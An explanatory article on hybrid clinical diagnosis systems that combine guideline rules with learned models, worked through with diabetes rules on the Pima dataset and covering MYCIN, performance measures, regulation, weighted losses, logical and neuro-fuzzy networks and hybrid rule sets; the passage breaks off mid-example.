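# Combining rules with machine learning for explainable clinical diagnosis

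## Rules, learned models and explanations in diagnosis

A hybrid diagnostic system is a computer program that helps clinicians diagnose patients. Its output depends on both explicit if-then rules and a machine-learning model fitted to the records of past patients. Clinicians can read the rules, but the learned model often predicts better. Developers hope to keep both advantages, and whether they succeed depends a good deal on how they combine the two parts.

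For a computer, diagnosis is a prediction. The inputs are findings, such as symptoms, measurements, test results, age and family history, and the output is a disease or the probability that the patient has it. Doctors also do much more, such as deciding which test to order next, but prediction is the part that rules and learned models can share.

Type 2 diabetes makes a convenient example, because two findings go a long way. One is body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters. The other is two-hour glucose, the level of sugar in the blood two hours after the patient drinks a measured dose of it. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, used two rules that earlier researchers had drawn from public health guidelines:

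- If BMI is at least 30 and two-hour glucose is at least 126, then diabetes.
- If BMI is at most 25 and two-hour glucose is at most 100, then healthy.

These rules concern the risk of diabetes and give glucose in milligrams per deciliter. Sirocchi and colleagues applied them to a well-known dataset of 768 women of the Pima, a Native American people with a very high rate of diabetes, to predict a diagnosis within five years. To diagnose current diabetes, a doctor would look for a two-hour glucose of 200 or more.

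Three hypothetical patients illustrate the rules. Patient A has a BMI of 33 and a glucose of 140, so the first rule applies and gives a diagnosis of diabetes. Patient B has a BMI of 24 and a glucose of 95, so the second rule applies and classifies the patient as healthy. Patient C has a BMI of 28 and a glucose of 115, so neither rule applies.

### Rule bases and the early expert systems

A rule base is a set of if-then statements like these two. Experts can write the rules, developers can take them from guidelines, and algorithms can learn them from data. The software finds the rules whose conditions match the patient's findings, adds their conclusions to those findings, and repeats until no further rule applies. With a third rule, "if diabetes and protein in the urine, then suspect diabetic kidney disease", patient A would need a second pass, because the new rule depends on the diabetes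 finding from the first pass.

MYCIN is the best-known early example. Bruce Buchanan, Edward Shortliffe and their colleagues built it at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. The program worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism, to the rules that could establish it, and then checked those rules' conditions. If a condition was unknown, it looked for other rules that could settle it, and if there were none, it prompted the doctor to enter the finding. One rule went roughly as follows: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7, where 1 is certainty) that the organism is *Bacteroides*. When two rules supported the same conclusion with weights a and b, the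 program combined them as a + b(1 − a), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82.

A doctor who wanted to know why MYCIN needed a finding could type WHY and see the rule it was working on. The explanation was a printout of the computation. In *Beyond Black-Box AI*, a review of AI in dementia care, Kang, Yang and colleagues (2025) find it ironic that systems from decades ago routinely gave reasons when many newer ones do not.

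Rule-based systems were laborious to build and maintain. Somebody has to turn experts' knowledge into conditions precise enough for a machine, and medicine is full of small details that matter. According to *CDSS-RM*, a paper on the design of decision-support software, this is one reason clinical expert systems keep to narrow, very well-defined problems. Somebody also has to revise the rules when the knowledge changes. PEIRS, a system from the early 1990s that added comments to chemical pathology reports, had about 950 rules. Its pathologists added and corrected them a few at a time, without going through programmers, and Kang and colleagues regard this as a key reason for the system's longevity.

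Even a well-kept rule base has gaps and sharp cutoffs. The rules give no answer for patient C, or for a woman with patient A's glucose and a BMI of 29.9, though the difference between 29.9 and 30 has no medical significance. Experts can write more rules for the cases in between, but they are least sure what those rules should be.

### Learned models

With a learned model nobody writes down the conclusions in advance. The developers choose a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, and an algorithm adjusts these until the outputs match the known outcomes of past patients as closely as it can manage. A very simple model for diabetes, with made-up parameters, might be:

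score = −9 + 0.1 × BMI + 0.045 × glucose

probability of diabetes = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

This gives patient A a probability of 65%, patient B 9% and patient C 26%. So patient C gets an answer, and a BMI of 29.9 gives almost the same probability as a BMI of 30.

That formula is easy to read because each extra point of BMI adds 0.1 to the score, whatever the glucose level. A neural network feeds the results of many similar formulas from one layer into the next, and by the second layer a single parameter has no clinical meaning. A random forest adds up the votes of many decision trees. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are much larger neural networks fitted mostly to text. All three are learned models that are usually called black boxes because a person cannot follow how they get from input to output.

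A system can be opaque for reasons other than complexity. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, cites the sociologist Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity that comes from deliberate secrecy, from the user's lack of technical training, and from the algorithm itself. Ten simple rules that a company refuses to publish are as opaque to a doctor as any neural network, and better explanation methods will not change that.

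Learned models have other weaknesses besides opacity that push people toward hybrids. Sirocchi and colleagues list several. Fitting a model takes data on many patients, which hospitals often do not have or cannot share. Sick patients are usually the minority, and most models do badly on the minority class. A model can also contradict an established guideline. The researchers hold that no error, however rare, would be ethically acceptable if a known rule could have prevented it. As stated, that seems too strong, since a rule can also cause errors. Their own dataset includes women who met the conditions of the diabetes rule but were not diagnosed within five years. Still, the worry about liability is real, because a hospital would find it hard to defend a missed case that its own printed protocol would have caught.

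### Measuring performance

Suppose 1,000 patients come in, 100 of them with the disease, and a system flags 80 of the sick and 90 of the healthy. Its sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is 80%, the share of sick patients it flags. Its precision is 47%, the share of flagged patients who are sick (80 out of 170). Its accuracy is 89%, the share of all patients it gets right. A system that called everybody healthy would have a higher accuracy, 90%.

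Precision also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were sick and the system flagged the same proportions of sick and healthy patients as before, it would catch 8 of the 10 and raise 99 false alarms, for a precision of about 7%. The same software can therefore be much less precise in general practice than in a specialist clinic. Sirocchi and colleagues trained a small neural network on data from the Pima women without any rules. It had a precision of 69% and a sensitivity of 60%, so it missed four in ten of the women who were later diagnosed.

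All of these figures depend on a cutoff, such as flagging everyone above 50%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need one. It is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC is fully meaningful only for graded scores. If a system outputs only yes or no, its AUROC equals the average of its sensitivity and the share of healthy patients it clears. In Sirocchi and colleagues' results, that average matches the AUROC to three decimals for 15 of the 16 models, which strongly suggests that they computed AUROC from yes-or-no outputs. If so, their AUROC figures probably understate how well the models rank patients, though comparisons between their models still have some value.

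Hybrids need a measure of their own, rule coverage, which is the share of patients whose prediction comes from the rules alone. Several papers call it transparency because the clinician gets a fully readable answer for these patients. Coverage is two out of three for patients A, B and C under the two diabetes rules. High coverage is of little use if the rules are wrong about the patients they cover, so it should be reported with the rules' accuracy on those patients.

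### Kinds of explanation and what they are for

An explanation can be global, covering how a model behaves over all patients, or local, covering a single prediction. For hybrids, the distinction between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations matters more. A person can read and apply an inherently interpretable model directly, so the model is its own explanation. Examples are a short rule list, a small decision tree and the two-input formula above. A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after the prediction, often by scoring how far each finding pushed the result up or down (feature attribution). This method only approximates the black box, so its fidelity, or how often the two give the same output, matters.

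The distinction between interpretable and opaque systems is less clear when a rule system is large. Each of PEIRS's 950 rules was readable, but probably nobody could keep all of them in mind at once, so a doctor could follow any one conclusion without being able to predict how the whole system would behave. Researchers disagree about whether choosing an interpretable model means giving up accuracy.

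People want explanations for at least three reasons, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another. The most immediate is to check a single prediction. Suppose the formula gives patient C a 26% chance of diabetes, and her doctor knows that the patient's mother and both sisters have the disease. If the doctor can see that the model used only BMI and glucose, she knows to adjust the estimate upward. If she sees only "26%", she cannot tell whether it already accounts for family history. As Kang and colleagues point out, she also has to defend the diagnosis to the patient, to colleagues and possibly in court.

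Hildt describes a case in which a model's lack of explanations may have limited its usefulness. Researchers in Copenhagen built a black-box model that monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. In tests, it recognized more arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster. Yet in a randomized trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than those without them. Hildt suggests that the missing explanations may have contributed, along with poor training and the many false alarms, but nobody has studied why the dispatchers did not act on more of the alerts.

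The case shows why it helps to distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is a clinician's stated belief that a system is dependable, and reliance is how far the clinician's decisions follow its advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, as the dispatchers seem to have done. An explanation is useful in clinical practice if it reduces both, whereas raising trust across the board would reduce only under-reliance.

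Auditing the whole model is a different job, usually done by developers, hospital safety teams or outside reviewers, and it needs a global view. In the Pima data, for example, almost half of the insulin values are missing, and the original file records them as zero. A developer who overlooked this could train a decision tree that treats an insulin level of zero as a finding. A doctor looking at one patient's result might never notice, but someone reading the full tree would see a branch for insulin equal to zero and recognize the error, because no living patient's reading should be zero.

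The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated January 29 that replaced a version from earlier that month, lists them. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information about the patient, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying primarily on the recommendation. For this last criterion, the agency recommends disclosing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and a plain-language description of how developers built and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. An analysis in the National Law Review reports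 that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it, presumably because an explanation doesn't protect patients if nobody has time to read it. A program that applied the two diabetes rules to a lab result would have a fair chance of exemption, but a model that reads scans would not qualify, even if it came with good explanations. In the European Union, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, the National Law Review reported that month.

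### Five ways to combine rules and a model

Kierner, Kucharski and Kierner (2023) reviewed clinical systems published between 1992 and 2022 and sorted hybrids into five arrangements by where the rules sit relative to the learned model. Ng (2024), in *Enhancing Medical Learning and Reasoning Systems*, diagrammed each system in that review and counted them.

| Arrangement | How it works | Diabetes example | Systems |
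|---|---|---|---|
| Rules before the model | Rules clean, sort or summarize the findings, and the model predicts from the result | Rules turn BMI and glucose into "low", "normal" or "high" before the model uses them | 12 |
| Rules after the model | The model processes raw data, and rules draw the conclusion from its output | A model detects damage in an eye photograph, and a rule combines that with the glucose value | 17 |
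| Rules in the training | Rules influence how the algorithm fits the parameters | Errors on patients whom the two rules classify correctly count extra during training | 5 |
| Rules in the structure | Rules fix part of the model's internal design | A decision tree starts with the two rules as its first splits | 34 |
| Both in parallel | Rules and model each reach an answer, and a further step merges them | The rules give patient C a neutral 0.5, and the program adds the model's probability | 1 |

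Ng counts 34 systems in the text with rules in their structure and 33 in a tally at the end of the paper, about half of the total either way. Many are neuro-fuzzy networks, in which the rules have graded conditions (a BMI of 29 might count as "high" to a degree of 0.8) and training adjusts how values are graded. After training, the rules may differ from those experts would have written, so a clinician may not recognize the reasoning.

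The single parallel system diagnoses the causes of acute abdominal pain. Ng reports that it identified the cause in 99% of cases and the severity in 66%, compared with 84% and 50% for physicians. The system's second half compares the new patient with stored cases, so it is a learned model only in a loose sense. One system is very little evidence on parallel designs, and this gap matters more because Kierner and colleagues thought such designs might offer the greatest transparency.

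These counts cover published research, which may differ a lot from what hospitals use, and they vary with the definition of a hybrid and the field of medicine. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, another scoping review, found 13 hybrids. Most of them (8) used a version of "rules before the model", in which medical knowledge selected the inputs to a data-driven method. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision Support* (2019) surveyed 75 papers from 2017 and 2018 and classed 49 systems as purely data-driven, 20 as purely knowledge-based and only 6 as hybrid.

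Ng also looked at why the 69 systems were built. Prediction accuracy was the main goal in all five groups. Explainability ranked second only where the rules come before the model, and in most of the other groups the second goal was to need less data. Many hybrids therefore exist for reasons that have little to do with how clinicians see them. Ng recommends particular arrangements for particular clinical tasks, but bases this on what each system's own paper reports and did not test the arrangements against each other on the same patients.

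Some designs do not fit clearly into the five-way scheme. A rule base could decide the clear cases, such as patients A and B, and pass only patient C to the learned model. A rule could also veto a model's diagnosis, or an algorithm could extract readable rules from a trained model. The clinician sees something different in each design, and for patient C may get either a reason for the diagnosis or only a number.

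## Rules that prepare the data and guide the training

Developers can use a rule base to clean the records a model learns from, to label them, to decide which training errors should count most, or to set part of the model's design. The trained model then usually makes the prediction on its own. A clinician may recognize the medical categories the model takes as input, but whether she can follow how it combines them depends on the design.

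Sirocchi and colleagues compared several of these techniques on the records of the 768 Pima women. For each technique they trained two models of the same kind, one with medical knowledge and one without. They split the records into ten parts with equal shares of diabetic women (about 35%), then trained on nine parts and tested on the tenth until each part had been the test set once. They repeated this ten times with new splits, so each figure below averages 100 tests. They used a corrected significance test because the training sets overlap heavily, which makes an ordinary test too lenient. They chose decision trees where they wanted readable branches, and random forests or small neural networks where performance mattered more.

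| Use of medical knowledge | Model | Accuracy, without → with | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements cut into clinical ranges | Decision tree | 71.2% → 68.8% | 66.4% → 63.2% | 57.9% → 54.9% |
| Missing values inferred from a causal diagram | Random forest | 71.3% → 72.0% | 63.9% → 64.1% | 58.9% → 59.8% |
| One redundant finding dropped | Random forest | 76.2% → 77.0% | 68.0% → 69.3% | 65.6% → 66.6% |
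| Three findings replaced by a clinical index | Decision tree | 72.1% → 71.9% | 64.2% → 65.0% | 57.9% → 57.3% |
| Some training errors weighted more | Neural network | 76.4% → 75.4% | 59.7% → 72.1% | 69.0% → 63.2% |
| Tree starts with the two diabetes rules | Decision tree | 71.3% → 69.5% | 66.8% → 67.0% | 58.1% → 55.6% |

Only the weighted errors changed any of these measures significantly, and they raised sensitivity but lowered precision. The main reason to use the other techniques is therefore readability.

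### Recasting the findings

Cutting measurements into clinical ranges (discretization) has the most visible effect on what a clinician reads. In the decision tree that Sirocchi and colleagues trained on raw numbers, one branch predicted no diabetes if glucose was at most 123.5, BMI at most 30.95, a family-history score at most 0.08, age at most 29 and pregnancies at most seven. A similar branch of the tree trained on ranges applied to women aged 35 or younger with at most one pregnancy whose glucose, BMI and family history were not "high". Doctors can interpret a high BMI more easily than a cutoff of 30.95 that happened to fit the training data.

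Accuracy, sensitivity and precision all fell by two to three points, and a non-significant result on 768 patients cannot rule out a real loss of that size. The researchers were therefore a little generous in concluding that this readability did not reduce accuracy. Ranges also bring back the sharp cutoffs that make rule bases awkward. Suppose the cutoffs in the two diabetes rules define the ranges, so that 25 to 30 is a medium BMI and 100 to 126 a medium glucose. Patient C (BMI 28, glucose 115) then falls into the same ranges as a woman with a BMI of 25.5 and a glucose of 102, although the simple formula from earlier gives them risks of 26% and 13%.

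Rules also need cutoffs, which *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) gets from a large language model. The language model must propose a cutoff for each finding, justify it clinically and rate the evidence as high, medium or low. It may also answer that no clear cutoff exists. This saves labor, but an expert still has to check the table, because a wrong cutoff would look as authoritative as a right one in the finished diagnostic model.

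Medical knowledge can also fill gaps in the records. Researchers usually replace the missing insulin readings in the Pima data with the median. Sirocchi and colleagues instead used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, to infer the most likely range. For three women with a high BMI, a strong family history and either high glucose or several pregnancies, the median method gave a low insulin value, while the network gave a medium or high one, which is much more plausible. Accuracy hardly changed. Both methods produce estimates, so a system that shows these values to clinicians should label them as estimates.

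The same diagram helped the researchers choose findings. It connects skin thickness to diabetes only through obesity, which BMI already measures, so they dropped skin thickness, with no loss in performance. A purely statistical filter would have kept all eight findings because each correlated with diabetes. The researchers expect larger benefits in fields such as genomics, where there are thousands of candidate findings and few of them matter.

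For the clinical index, they replaced BMI, insulin and age with a standard estimate of how well the body responds to insulin:

index = 0.222 − 0.00333 × BMI − 0.0000779 × insulin − 0.000422 × age

One extra point of BMI lowers the index about as much as eight extra years of age. The index became the second most important input, after glucose, and the tree performed as well as before, though only on the 51% of women whose records had the necessary values. The index replaces three separate quantities with one that is familiar to doctors who use it, but doctors who don't know it can no longer see the patient's BMI.

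### Records labeled by rules

A model also needs a label for each record, meaning the diagnosis it should learn to predict. Doctors' time is expensive, so developers sometimes use rules to assign the labels, which are then only as accurate as the rules. In *Integrating Symbolic Knowledge and Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Sirocchi and Montagna tested the two diabetes rules alone on the Pima data and found a precision of 71%. If developers had used the diabetes rule to label these women, about three in ten "diabetes" labels would have been wrong, judged by the five-year outcome, and women like patient C would have had no label.

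Labeling by rule can also make the learned model redundant. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a screening system for metabolic syndrome, a cluster of risk factors diagnosed when a patient meets at least three of five criteria. Their random forest predicts the syndrome from age, sex, blood fats, fasting glucose, waist size and blood pressure, and the last four are essentially the criteria themselves. When all four have been measured, the forest can at best relearn a rule that the software could apply directly. It is useful only when blood tests are missing and the system has to estimate their results from body measurements.

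Labels made by rules make more sense as a starting point for training. Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, wrote treatment guidelines as a decision tree that chose among 38 drug combinations. They generated artificial patients, used the tree to pick their treatments, and trained a neural network on these choices until it matched the guidelines about 85% of the time. They then trained it further on real patients' outcomes. Agreement with the guidelines fell to 67%, while accuracy in predicting whether a treatment would control blood sugar without weight gain rose from 53% to 62%.

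The network was trained to choose treatments, but a diagnostic model trained this way would face the same trade-off. It is still unclear whether the departures from the guidelines helped patients. Of the 34 test cases where the actual treatment matched the network's choice, 22 met both goals, compared with 20 of the 37 where doctors had followed the guidelines. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.48).

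Rules can also constrain synthetic patient records. In *The Cardiologist Driving Synthetic AI*, clinicians look for implausible records in the generated data and turn each problem they find into a rule that the generator must follow in the next round.

### Weighting some errors more

Training needs a number for how wrong each prediction is, known as the loss. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the standard choice is

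L = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and p is the predicted probability. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small. Sirocchi and colleagues changed it as follows:

- If a rule applies and gives the true label, the loss is (α + 1) × L.
- Otherwise, the loss is L.

They set α to 3, so mistakes on patients whom the rules classify correctly count four times as much. Suppose the model gives patient A a 65% probability of diabetes. If she does develop it, the diabetes rule was right, and her loss rises from 0.43 to 1.72. If she doesn't, the rule was wrong, and her loss stays at 1.05. Patient C's loss always has the ordinary weight because no rule covers her.

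The network's sensitivity rose from 59.7% to 72.1%. It would find roughly 33 more of the 268 diabetic women in the data, but would also raise roughly 40 more false alarms. Among women whom the rules classify correctly, the network's accuracy rose from 90% to 97%.

Most of the gain in cases found probably came from giving diabetic women more weight, rather than from the medical knowledge in the rules. The rules are right about some 200 women, about 150 of whom are diabetic. Quadrupling the weight of these 200 raises the diabetic women's share of the total from 35% to about 53%, and almost any scheme that did this would find more cases and raise more false alarms. Sirocchi and colleagues had given extra weight to the diabetic women in their trees and forests, but apparently not in the plain network. When Sirocchi and Montagna did so for a network without any rules, they got a sensitivity of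 74.6% and a precision of 63.4%, at least as good as the rule-weighted network. The two networks differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting.

The weighting also distorts the probabilities. For women who meet the diabetes rule and have a true risk of q, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is 4q / (1 + 3q), so a true risk of 65% comes out as 88%. A doctor who read that as a probability would be badly misled, unless the developers had corrected the scale afterward. Patient C's prediction may change too. Her record has no extra weight, but the network uses the same parameters for all patients, so changes made to fit patient A can affect her prediction. Her doctor would see BMI, glucose and a percentage, but couldn't tell how much two rules that don't apply to her had changed that percentage.

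The researchers acknowledge that their weights were arbitrary. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues tried values of α from 0.5 to 4 on the same data. Performance peaked between 1 and 1.5, and the network was less accurate than one trained without rules when α was above 2. At 1.5, sensitivity rose from 59.9% to 68.9%, precision fell from 68.4% to 65.7%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

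To choose between such similar models, they proposed a measure called relative accuracy. Among the patients whom the clinical protocol classifies correctly, it is the share whom the model also classifies correctly. It rose from 90.3% to 96.5%. A hospital worried about liability should want this number, but it leaves out patients whom the protocol misjudges or doesn't cover. All the errors it counted came from the network missing diabetic women, so simply lowering the cutoff for a positive result would also have raised it.

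Other developers directly penalize a model for contradicting medical knowledge. *A Genomics-Guided Multimodal Contrastive Learning Framework for Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* adds a term to the loss for each guideline the model violates, and another if higher genetic risk leads the model to predict a less aggressive cancer. These are soft constraints, which strong enough data can override. A diabetes model could have a similar penalty that applies whenever raising a patient's glucose lowers her predicted risk. According to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Pazzani and colleagues showed in the early 2000s that experts preferred learned rules that respected such one-way relationships, and that the constraint did not hurt performance.

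In systems that read scans or text, the guideline can be harder to find in the result. *RAD* (2025) trains its network to place a patient's images and notes close to the matching disease guideline in an internal numerical space that clinicians cannot inspect directly. *MedGuideX* (2026) keeps more of the guideline visible by converting recommendations into decision trees, with conditions such as "age at least 65", and training a large language model to follow the same paths in its reasoning. A doctor can compare the written reasoning with the guideline step by step.

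Models trained on guidelines also learn their faults. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) warns that a language model trained this way can give fluent but outdated advice, and that the guidelines it was trained on come mainly from rich countries. The diabetes rules have a similar weakness, because they come from a guideline that was neither the newest nor the most complete of the several conflicting ones available to Sirocchi and colleagues.

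### Rules built into the structure

A decision tree can start with the rules. In Sirocchi and colleagues' version, the tree first separated women who met the diabetes rule, women who met the healthy rule, and everyone else. Every woman in the healthy-rule group was healthy, so that group needed no further branches. The other two groups each got their own tree.

A clinician can follow every step of the result, but predictions did not improve. Accuracy fell by about two points, which was not significant, and the accuracy of Sirocchi and Montagna's similar tree fell from 72.1% to 67.6%. One likely reason is that the diabetes-rule group contains only about 200 women, about 30% of them without diabetes, so further branches there mostly fit noise.

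Patient C is in the third group, which Sirocchi and Montagna call the gray zone. It includes about two-thirds of the women and about 116 of the 268 who developed diabetes. All six of the researchers' ordinary models performed poorly on this group, and only the decision tree identified more than half of the diabetic women in it. The eight findings may not contain enough information about these patients.

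Sirocchi and Montagna used a method that adds a small module to a neural network for each rule. The module computes a smooth version of the rule from the patient's findings and passes the result to the rest of the network. They kept the modules' parameters fixed so that training could not change the rules. Sensitivity rose from 74.6% to 78.3% and accuracy from 75.2% to 75.9%, while precision fell from 63.4% to 62.8%. The gains are modest, but they come on top of class weighting, so they are stronger evidence for the rules than the weighted loss results. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Supporting Chronic Disease Diagnosis and Monitoring* (2025), Magnini, Ciatto and colleagues also tested built-in medical knowledge on degraded data and reported improvements on several clinical measures. A doctor can read the rules in such a network but cannot see how much weight the later layers give them.

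### Logical neural networks

A logical neural network makes the whole calculation follow the form of a rule. Ordinary rules are hard to train because their conditions are all or nothing, and a tiny change in a cutoff usually changes no prediction, so the algorithm has nothing to guide it. A logical neural network gives each condition a truth value between 0 and 1 instead. For two conditions with truth values x and y, it computes

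x AND y = β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y)

and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much a shortfall in each condition hurts, and training adjusts them along with β. Constraints on all three keep the formula close to ordinary logic, so that the result is nearly true only if both conditions are.

If "high BMI" rises from 0 at a BMI of 25 to 1 at 30, and "high glucose" from 0 at 100 to 1 at 126, patient C scores about 0.6 on both. With illustrative values of 1.15 for β and 1.2 for each weight, the diabetes rule gives 1.15 − 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.19 for patient C, 1 for patient A and 0 for patient B. Patient C's doctor can check this by hand and see that both findings are partly elevated. But the 0.19 depends on the chosen version of AND. Multiplying the truth values, another common choice, gives 0.36, and taking the smaller gives 0.6. The doctor has no medical basis for deciding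 which of these values is right.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, wrote five rule structures for the Pima data and learned the thresholds and weights in training. A rule with only glucose and BMI found 36% of the diabetic women in the test set. A rule that required family history, insulin and age all to be high found 2 of the 55 diabetic women. Structures that joined two or three alternative routes to a diagnosis with OR did much better. The best had an accuracy of 80.52% and an AUROC of 0.8457, compared with 76.95% and 0.8342 for a random forest.

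That lead is uncertain. The logical networks' accuracies correspond to whole numbers of patients in a test set of 154, so 80.52% is 124 correct answers. The random forest's 76.95% is impossible with 154 patients but matches 591 out of 768, and the other conventional models' accuracies also match whole numbers out of 768. The researchers therefore probably evaluated the conventional models by cross-validation on all 768 women and the logical networks on a single held-out fifth. With 154 patients, the margin of error is about six points either way, which is larger than the lead. Choosing the best of five network structures on the same test set also inflates the winner's accuracy. The readable model seems to have done about as well as the random forest, which would still be a good result.

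The learned thresholds are a bigger problem for clinicians. In one of the two most accurate models, one route to a diagnosis is glucose above 58, BMI above 20, insulin above 396 and more than three pregnancies. Nearly every woman has a two-hour glucose above 58, and an insulin of 396 is extreme. The summary statistics also include glucose and BMI readings of zero, so the researchers seem to have treated missing values as measurements.

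Lu and colleagues suggest that low thresholds compensate for the strictness of AND, and they describe the glucose and BMI thresholds as consistent with clinical knowledge. That is hard to accept for glucose. The thresholds also don't act as sharp cutoffs, because the network multiplies each finding by a smooth function of its distance from the threshold. If the findings run from 0 to 1, as the method requires, that function can only vary between about 0.27 and 0.73, so a patient's score barely changes when a finding crosses its threshold. A doctor who read "glucose above 58" as an ordinary clinical rule would misunderstand the model.

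Lu and colleagues wrote the structures themselves, which they note depends heavily on expertise and may introduce experts' biases. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025), Perreault, Inoue and colleagues instead let the network learn which conditions to join with AND, OR and NOT, and they report relevant, readable rules on medical examples. Searching for a good structure is then difficult because the number of possible structures is enormous, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

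### Neuro-fuzzy networks

Neuro-fuzzy networks, which account for many of the hybrids in Ng's count, also use graded conditions, but they usually apply many rules at once. One layer converts each measurement into degrees of "low", "medium" and "high". The next multiplies those degrees to get the strength of each rule, and the last layers average the rules' conclusions, weighted by strength. Training adjusts both the conclusions and how measurements are converted into degrees.

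Suppose a network has only fuzzy versions of the two diabetes rules. Patient C's BMI and glucose are each "high" to a degree of 0.6 and "low" to a degree of 0.4, so the diabetes rule has a strength of 0.36 and the healthy rule 0.16. The average weighted by strength is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or 69% in favor of diabetes, far above the simple formula's 26%. The rules don't specify how common diabetes is among women whose BMI and glucose fall between low and high, so the network has to learn that from data.

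The other difficulty is the number of rules. A complete rule base for eight findings with three ranges each would need 6,561. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) treats finding the smallest adequate number of rules as critical to readability. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) lets developers set the maximum number of rules and conditions before training. *Radiomics-driven neuro-fuzzy framework for rule generation to enhance explainability*, a study of brain tumor scans, uses only three image features, with three, three and two ranges, so there are at most 18 combinations. However, few clinicians have an intuition for what counts as a "medium" value of an image statistic.

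*KANFIS* (2026) cuts the number of rules in a model of medical records and matches the six most important ones to published research. This check is sensible but weak, because a determined reader can find a study to support almost any plausible rule.

A model with few rules can also be hard to read. *Development and Validation of Non-Invasive Machine-Learning Screening Models for Pediatric Malnutrition* describes a neuro-fuzzy model trained on 142 records of hospitalized children. The algorithm, which set the number of rules automatically, produced a single rule with 30 conditions. Although the rule is an if-then statement, no doctor could apply it at the bedside or say which conditions had decided a particular child's result.

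## Rules that settle clear cases before a learned model

A system can also apply its rules first and use a black-box model only for patients the rules cannot diagnose, such as patient C. If a rule applies to a new patient, the rule's conclusion is the diagnosis. Patient A's doctor can then read the complete reason for the diagnosis, because the rule alone produced it.

Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, compares using rules first to how hospitals divide their work. A resident or a nurse can diagnose a patient with textbook symptoms, and irregular cases go to more experienced doctors. Using rules first can also reduce testing, since a rule needs only the findings it mentions, while the black box usually needs the full set.

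Guideline rules are not ideal for settling clear cases, since the two diabetes rules leave most of the Pima women in the gray zone. Wang instead used an algorithm that learns rules from data by searching for groups of patients on whom a short rule does about as well as the black box.

### Hybrid rule sets

Wang called the result a hybrid rule set, and Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, developed it further. It has a positive rule set, whose rules all conclude that the patient has the disease, and a negative rule set, whose rules all conclude that she doesn't. The software works through them in a fixed order:

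1. If any positive rule applies, predict disease.
2. Otherwise, if any negative rule applies, predict no disease.
3. Otherwise, use the black box's prediction.

A patient who meets both a positive and a negative rule counts as sick. Rule coverage is 0 for a black box alone and 1 for rules alone.

Suppose rules diagnose 600 of 1,000 patients and get 95% of them right, while the black box would have got 96% of the same patients right. The other 400 are harder to diagnose, and the black box gets 80% of them right.

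| | 600 clear cases | 400 other cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 576 right | 320 right | 896 right (89.6%) |
| Rules, then black box | 570 right | 320 right | 890 right (89.0%) |

The hybrid gets six more patients wrong, so giving 60% of patients an exact explanation lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. The drop always equals the coverage times the accuracy gap on the covered patients (here 0.6 × 1 point), because both systems give the same answer for everyone else.

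Training has to weigh this cost against the benefit. Wang and Lin's algorithm looks for the rules that give the lowest value of

Λ = ℓ + α₁ × Ω − α₂ × E

where ℓ is the hybrid's error rate (including the black box's errors), Ω is the total number of conditions in the rules, and E is the coverage. Suppose the rules in the example have four conditions, α₁ is 0.001 and α₂ is 0.02. The hybrid scores 0.110 + 0.004 − 0.012 = 0.102, which beats the black box's 0.104. If α₂ is 0.01, the hybrid scores 0.108 and the algorithm would rather have no rules at all. So α₂ is a price. At 0.02, the developers would give up at most two points of accuracy for full coverage. No data can tell them the right price, and clinicians should probably have a say in it.

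There are too many possible rule sets to try them all, so the algorithm builds sets from candidate rules, which are combinations of findings that are common in the data. It starts with no rules and adds or removes one at a time. Early on it sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck, but it does this less as the search goes on. The algorithm needs only the black box's predictions for the training patients, so a hospital could put rules in front of a commercial product without seeing inside it. It also discards candidate rules that cover too few patients to make up for their penalty. This helps prevent overfitting, but it means that patients with rare presentations will nearly always go to the black box.

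Wang gives an example learned from a well-known set of heart disease records:

- If age is under 35 and maximum heart rate is at least 178, then heart disease.
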